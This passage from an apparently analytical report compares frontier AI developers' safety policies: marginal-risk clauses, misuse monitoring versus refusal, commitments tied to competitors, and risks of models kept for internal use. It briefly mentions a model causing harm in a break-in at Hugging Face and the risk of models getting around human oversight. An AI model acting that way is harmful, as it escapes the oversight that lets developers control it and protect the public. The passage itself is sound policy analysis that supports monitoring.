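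OpenAI's clause, described earlier, has more conditions. Among other things, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic relies on disclosure and higher-level approval. If it considers the risk from the whole industry's models high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in the Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe in the report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's contribution to the overall risk is small.

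There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If hostile users can use an equally helpful model, as in the chikungunya case, a block achieves little and still hinders every honest biologist. Anthropic adds that careful developers who paused while others continued would lose their ability to do safety research, though it acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

But every company can make the same argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unguarded model causes 2,000 expected deaths a year. A second unguarded model might add only 50, because most attackers already have what they need, and a third would add even fewer. Each release looks nearly harmless by itself, but if the rival then repairs its safeguards, hardly anyone is safer, because attackers can use the other two models. A marginal-risk argument is valid only while the rival's model remains available. A company that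 relies on one should therefore restore its own safeguards when that changes, but none of the conditions described above requires this.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival slows the decline but sets no minimum, since a safeguard that takes two hours to break would satisfy it if the rival's takes one. The condition on overall risk is a better limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

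These comparisons are also likely to underrate rivals that rely on detection. An outsider can send a rival's model harmful requests and count the refusals, but cannot see whether an investigator reads the conversation the next day. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that a rival with good monitoring has weak safeguards, and lower its own.

The availability of a rival model without safeguards also weakens the case for blocking much more than the case for monitoring. Refusing a request achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. But if the attacker uses a monitored service anyway, the company may learn who they are and what they are planning, which it would never learn if they ran an open model on their own hardware. A developer that invokes marginal risk should therefore be slow to cut its investigations team, even if it relaxes its classifiers.

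### Acting alone

Anthropic's policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can already make such arguments, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying its model if necessary to do so. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match that protection, but it won't necessarily delay its model.

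The first two commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that is dangerous only in biology triggers neither. They also leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The third commitment could matter more for misuse monitoring, because if a rival showed that it could cheaply link harmful requests across accounts, Anthropic would have to try to catch up.

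Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company's good practice can lead others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to race faster to build more powerful models, and he considers even Anthropic's level of safety woefully inadequate. He objects to the whole strategy rather than to marginal-risk clauses specifically, but his objection applies to them too, because a faster race makes it more likely that some company will release a poorly guarded model and give the others an excuse to do the same.

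Holding back a model may cost companies less than they fear. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delays. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading, and a company with less money might not be able to afford a delay.

### Keeping a model inside the company

Hostile customers cannot reach a model that a company keeps for its own use, and the frameworks partly reflect this. Google requires its deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models only in some cases, where it addresses the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

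People with access to an internal model can still misuse it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk. But people with working access, such as the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms, can misuse a model without stealing it. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers protect against even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, and take account of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products.

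A model can also cause harm without any hostile user, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI warned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training and other internal work in which models used tools.

When a company holds a model back, its monitors have to watch staff instead of customers. Staff are easier to investigate because there are fewer of them and the company knows who they are. But they often need to work with the safeguards off, and a security researcher's normal work may look like an attack. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This would cover far more than the sampling it uses now.

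A company also learns less from a model it keeps internal. The model has no customers whose misuse could reveal a mistaken threat model, and outside bounty hunters cannot test it unless the company gives them access. Outsiders may also hear little about it. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an unreleased model only if it significantly raises the risk from misaligned AI or automated research, so a model that was much more dangerous in biology alone could stay in internal use without appearing in a report.
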